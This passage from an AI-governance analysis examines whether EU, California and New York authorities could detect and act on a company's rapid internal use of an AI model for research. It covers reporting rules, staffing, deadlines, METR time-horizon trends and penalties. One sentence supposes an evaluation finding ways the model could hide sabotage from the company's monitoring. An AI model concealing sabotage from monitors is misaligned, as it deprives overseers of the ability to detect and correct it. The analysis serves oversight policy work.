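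Cal OES would receive no incident report. At the end of March it would get a summary of the assessment that the company made before giving staff the model. The summary might describe a tool that helps researchers with experiments, which would have been accurate when the company made the assessment. If the company had since reassessed the risk of losing control of the model, the summary due at the end of June might mention that the model now runs most experiments. The company would not have to mention the faster progress. If its framework required a new assessment only for a new model, there might be nothing to summarise.

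New York's DFS office would receive much the same, assuming the company used the model in the state. But suppose the office had already made a rule requiring each summary to state what share of experiments AI ran and how much computing power its agents used. The June figures would be several times those from March. An official could notice the change and ask about it without understanding the experiments.

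The AI Office might already know that the model existed. On the wide reading of the AI Act, the company would have had to notify the Commission when it expected the model to pass 10^25 operations. If the company had signed the code of practice, its report on the model would also describe how it was using the model to develop others. But the company would decide whether the rise from 10% to 70% was important enough to justify updating the report. On the narrow reading, the Act would require neither the notification nor the report, because the company had not released the model.

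The AI Office would learn much more from a specific request. If it asked in April whether the company used AI in its research, the company could truthfully answer that it did so extensively and under human supervision. If the Office instead asked how much computing power AI agents had used in each month since January, and which decisions needed a person's approval, the answers would show that this use had risen suddenly and that human supervision was limited. On the narrow reading, the company could object to questions about a model it had never placed on the market. The Office would then have to connect its questions to the older model, for instance by showing that the new model was writing the older one's updates.

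An evaluation of the model in May could confirm that it was able to design and run experiments with little help. It might also find ways the model could hide sabotage from the company's monitoring, which the company's documents would not reveal if nobody there had looked for them. But the test results would be the same whether the company used the model for 10% or 70% of its experiments.

The company might attribute the faster progress to new chips delivered in March. To check this, the AI Office would need figures for total computing power and the agents' share of it, as well as test scores from before and after the delivery. It could ask for all of these in its first request.

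## Whether regulators can act in time and with enough force

An official who wants monthly figures on computing power has to know that the figures exist, request them, wait for the reply and understand it before the company moves on to its next model. This requires time and skilled staff. If the company doesn't want to answer, the regulator also needs a penalty large enough to change its mind.

### Staff and money at the AI Office

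In June 2026 the AI Office had more than 140 staff, of whom over 40 worked in its AI safety unit. Henna Virkkunen gave these figures to a member of the European Parliament, and Pisonero Hernández reported them in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Christoph considers the unit too small for its task and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

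Forty people could still do a fair amount of work on internal use. METR's autumn study of Anthropic took two and a half full-time people eleven weeks. Two such studies a year at each of five companies would occupy about six people. But the 40 staff also deal with biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and the 2026 amendments gave the AI Office many more AI systems to supervise.

Regulators must also divide their attention between internal use and other priorities. Bertuzzi's *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* reports that Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology urges the Commission not to spend its enforcement resources solely on cyberattacks and loss of control. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, wants the AI Office to use its limited capacity on the priorities it shares with the regulators of online platforms.

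The AI Office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* describes a tender worth €9.08 million for technical help, divided into six lots. Five of them cover particular risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- offensive hacking
- loss of control
- harmful manipulation
- wider effects on society

SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop biological tests as part of a consortium led by FAR.AI, and Technopolis Group is working on the risks to society. Contractors who prepare tests in advance can save weeks once the AI Office has access to a model. None of the five lots specifically covers automated AI research, though the work on loss of control may overlap with it.

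### Staff and money in California and New York

The governor's budget for 2026–27 gave Cal OES $3 billion and 1,914 positions, according to the California Senate Budget Committee. These totals are a poor guide to its capacity on AI, because the agency also responds to disasters, distributes grants to victims of crime and runs the state's homeland security strategy. It oversees the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, whose staff might be able to assess a report that a model had escaped its sandbox. There appears to be no public information on how many people read internal-use summaries or whether any of them have worked on AI.

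New York's DFS office is very new. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee on 21 September 2026, a little over three months before the RAISE Act takes effect. He is Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had been head of compliance at an AI security company (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The office opened its registration portal for developers on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, 2026, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*). Large developers pay the office's costs, so it should be able to pay for specialists more easily than most state agencies can, but it still has to recruit them.

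New York's attorney general, Letitia James, announced an AI unit on 17 November. It will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act and provide technical expertise for other investigations. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), the unit will also work on privacy, scams, chatbots that talk to children, and AI-generated intimate images. It will probably receive complaints about these problems every week but may never receive evidence about an unreleased model.

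The attorney general's office in each state does not appear to have published how many of its staff work on frontier AI. Only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, so if the office's lawyers are busy, a developer runs little risk of being penalized for a false summary.

### The calendar

The table combines deadlines in the laws with the time that authorities actually took in 2026.

| Authority | Step | Time |
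|---|---|---|
| AI Office | From gaining its powers to sending its first requests | About ten weeks |
| AI Office | Receiving and assessing the replies | Eight weeks by 6 December, and not finished |
| AI Office | Consulting the AI Board before a model evaluation | No deadline |
| AI Office | Getting access to a model | The Commission sets a deadline each time |
| AI Office | Hearing a company's response to preliminary findings | At least 21 days |
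| Cal OES | Receiving an internal-use summary | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule |
| Cal OES | Receiving an incident report | 15 days from discovery |
| California's attorney general | From OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack to a subpoena | About ten weeks |
| California's attorney general | From the same announcement to a lawsuit | 17 weeks |
| DFS office | Receiving an internal-use summary | Every three months, or another schedule it accepts |
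| DFS office | Receiving an incident report | 72 hours |

The AI Office and California's attorney general each took between ten and twelve weeks after OpenAI's announcement to formally demand information, although the AI Office had no power to do so for the first 12 days. Both already knew what had happened, so an authority that first had to identify which company to question would probably take longer.

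A company can ask the AI Office for more time if it gives reasons before the deadline expires. Under the European Commission's implementing regulation, officials must consider whether an extension would harm the investigation. They can therefore refuse one when a model is in daily use, but a company acting in good faith may need weeks to produce thousands of records.

Fines take much longer. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and imposed the first fine two years later. This delay matters less for detection, because officials learn most of the facts before they decide on a penalty. But a company that expects no fine for two years may feel little pressure to answer their questions promptly.

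Full enforcement begins only in August 2027 for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. If the AI Office wants to ask about an unreleased model through a product the company already sells, it should therefore choose a newer product.

### What a time horizon is

Whether ten weeks is slow depends on how much models change in that time. The best-known measure of this is METR's time horizon, which rates a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can complete.

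foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, explains the calculation in three steps. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete a range of tasks. They then estimate how the model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer for people. The time horizon is the length at which this chance reaches a chosen level, usually 50%. If a model succeeds at half of the tasks that take an expert eight hours, its time horizon is eight hours. The model itself may need only 20 minutes, because the eight hours describe the difficulty of the task.

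In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reported that AI models' time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, time horizons grow by a factor of 2^(t/3.6) in t months. The best public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

| Interval | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|
| 72 hours, New York's deadline for incident reports | 1.02 times |
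| 15 days, California's deadline for incident reports | 1.1 times |
| Three months between internal-use summaries | 1.8 times |
| 2 August to 6 December 2026, the AI Office's first four months with its powers | 2.2 times |
| One year between reviews of a developer's framework | 10 times |

If the best model had a time horizon of 27 hours when a developer sent one summary, the best model's time horizon would be about 48 hours when the next summary arrived three months later. An official relying on the first summary just before the second arrived would be reading about a much weaker model. The trend matters little for incident reports because their deadlines are so short.

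### Why the trend does not measure research speed

These figures illustrate how quickly an official's information could go out of date, but they do not measure the pace of a company's research. Time horizons could keep doubling every 3.6 months even if researchers worked at a constant pace, just as savings keep doubling at a fixed interest rate. If research sped up, the doubling time would probably get shorter.

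METR's main tasks also have answers that a computer can check, unlike much research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the resulting evaluations useful. A model with a time horizon of several days might therefore still be poor at choosing what to study.

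The individual numbers are uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66. There were few very long tasks, and METR had often estimated how long people would take on them instead of measuring it. The growth rate is more reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tried several ways of handling the uncertainty about human times, and none changed the growth rate by 10% or more. If the doubling time changed by 10% in either direction, the time horizon would grow by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9 in three months. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could bias the trend.

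Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, raises a more serious objection. He compared task lengths estimated from METR's trend with data from OpenAI and Google about work their staff gave to AI. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those AI could handle at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. OpenAI's figure also grew more slowly between June and October than the trend implied. Real work is messier than a test, so internal use may change less in three months than the table suggests. But a company's unreleased models may be well ahead of the public ones that METR tested.

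These objections do not change the practical conclusion for a regulator. Even if the abilities that matter inside a company doubled only once a year, a framework reviewed annually could describe safeguards for models half as capable as those in use.

### Alphabet's fine in the EU and in the states

Christoph calculates that 3% of Alphabet's worldwide annual turnover would exceed €9 billion, which implies a turnover of more than €300 billion. The figure assumes the Commission counts the whole group's turnover. A company with that turnover takes in €1 million in less than two minutes.

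California's maximum penalty of $1 million equals less than two minutes of Alphabet's revenue, and New York's maximum of $3 million for a later violation equals about five minutes. The states can seek a separate penalty for each violation, but California would have to prove thousands of violations to match the EU's maximum. Amendments cut California's maximum from $10 million, according to an analysis by the California Legislature, though even that amount would have been small for Alphabet.

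Suppose an honest report about weak monitoring would delay a product and cost the company $50 million. In California, a false report would save the company $49 million even if the state were certain to discover it and win the maximum penalty of $1 million for one violation. In the EU, treating euros and dollars as equal, a false report would lose the company money on average if the chance of paying a €9 billion fine were more than about 0.6%. For a €900 million fine, the threshold would be about 6%.

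This comparison leaves out other consequences of lying. Customers and shareholders could sue, employees might resign, and an attorney general could bring claims under older laws. These could harm the company many times more than the state penalty, but only if the lie becomes known.

A very large fine can also discourage honesty. A developer that has already broken the EU's safety rules may think that telling the truth guarantees a fine, while lying carries the same maximum fine but gives it a chance of paying nothing. The state laws create less of this problem because they mainly penalise companies for failing to report, misleading people or breaking their own promises. A developer that honestly reports an incident has not violated these laws just because the incident happened.

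The Commission could reduce the problem by publicly promising lower fines to companies that report their own failures early, as it does for cartel members. Article 101 already requires the Commission to take account of a company's commitments, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

### The EU's leverage over American companies

The AI Act applies to foreign companies that sell their models in the EU, and the Commission's strongest threat is to restrict those sales. This gives a company with millions of European customers a powerful reason to cooperate. A company could delay its European launches, and Bertuzzi expects some advanced models to arrive a few weeks after they appear elsewhere, but leaving the EU altogether would cost far more than answering the AI Office's questions.

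The threat of losing European revenue is weaker when a company's most valuable model is one it does not sell. If automated research promised to put a developer a year ahead of its competitors, the developer might rather lose some of that revenue than pause the research or let outsiders examine it. No leading developer has publicly made this choice, but it would become more tempting as AI did more of the research.

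The US government may also resist. Michael McNamara, a member of the European Parliament, told Bertuzzi that the Trump administration could treat enforcement as an attack on American commercial interests, as it had when the Commission enforced its rules on digital markets. The Commission might then accept weaker commitments or hesitate to impose a fine. A confidential request for information is less likely to cause a dispute than a fine of €9 billion, so political pressure may hinder detection less than it hinders punishment.

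Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have their headquarters in California, so the state can enforce a subpoena against them in its courts and does not need to threaten their market access.

### Whether federal law will override the states

The main danger to the state laws is federal action. President Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, although StateScoop describes the order as banning states from enforcing their AI laws. A court would have to block the state law, or Congress would have to override it.

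Congress had not overridden state AI laws by mid-November 2026. The Great American AI Act, which would do so and which state lawmakers oppose for that reason, was still a discussion draft. It would also authorise $100 million a year for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. California's law remains in force, and New York is preparing to apply its own in January. A White House official told Spangler in September that conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation, so the pressure to override them is unlikely to disappear.

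If Congress overrode both laws, Cal OES and the DFS office could stop receiving internal-use summaries. How much this weakened detection would depend on whether a federal agency received similar summaries. The attorneys general might keep their powers against fraud and unfair business practices, but developers would probably argue that a broad federal law had limited those too. Even without a federal override, a developer facing a penalty could challenge the state law itself and delay the case for months.

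### Faster ways to act

Supporters of the EU's arrangement can reply that the Commission does not always have to follow the slow steps in the calendar. The implementing regulation sets no minimum waiting period for urgent interim measures, so the Commission could act within days if its power to order them survived a legal challenge. In California and New York, the attorney general can ask a court for an urgent order under general laws against unlawful business practices, although a judge would want evidence.

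These measures shorten the time between discovering a danger and stopping it, so they help only after an authority has discovered the danger.

Voluntary contact can help earlier, as it did when OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the AI Office could compel them to. Pisonero Hernández notes that Anthropic also offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. But the company decides whether to make contact, and OpenAI's delay in disclosing the wiki incident shows that even a developer in regular contact with officials may wait weeks.

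An authority could depend less on a company's goodwill by requesting information regularly. The AI Office might send one request for monthly figures over the next six months, although it is unclear whether Article 91 allows requests for records that do not exist yet. The DFS office has clearer authority because it can add reporting duties by rule. It could require a report within 15 days whenever a developer gives a new model to its researchers or lets AI agents start training runs without approval. On METR's trend, models would improve by about 10% before such a report arrived, compared with almost 80% between quarterly summaries.
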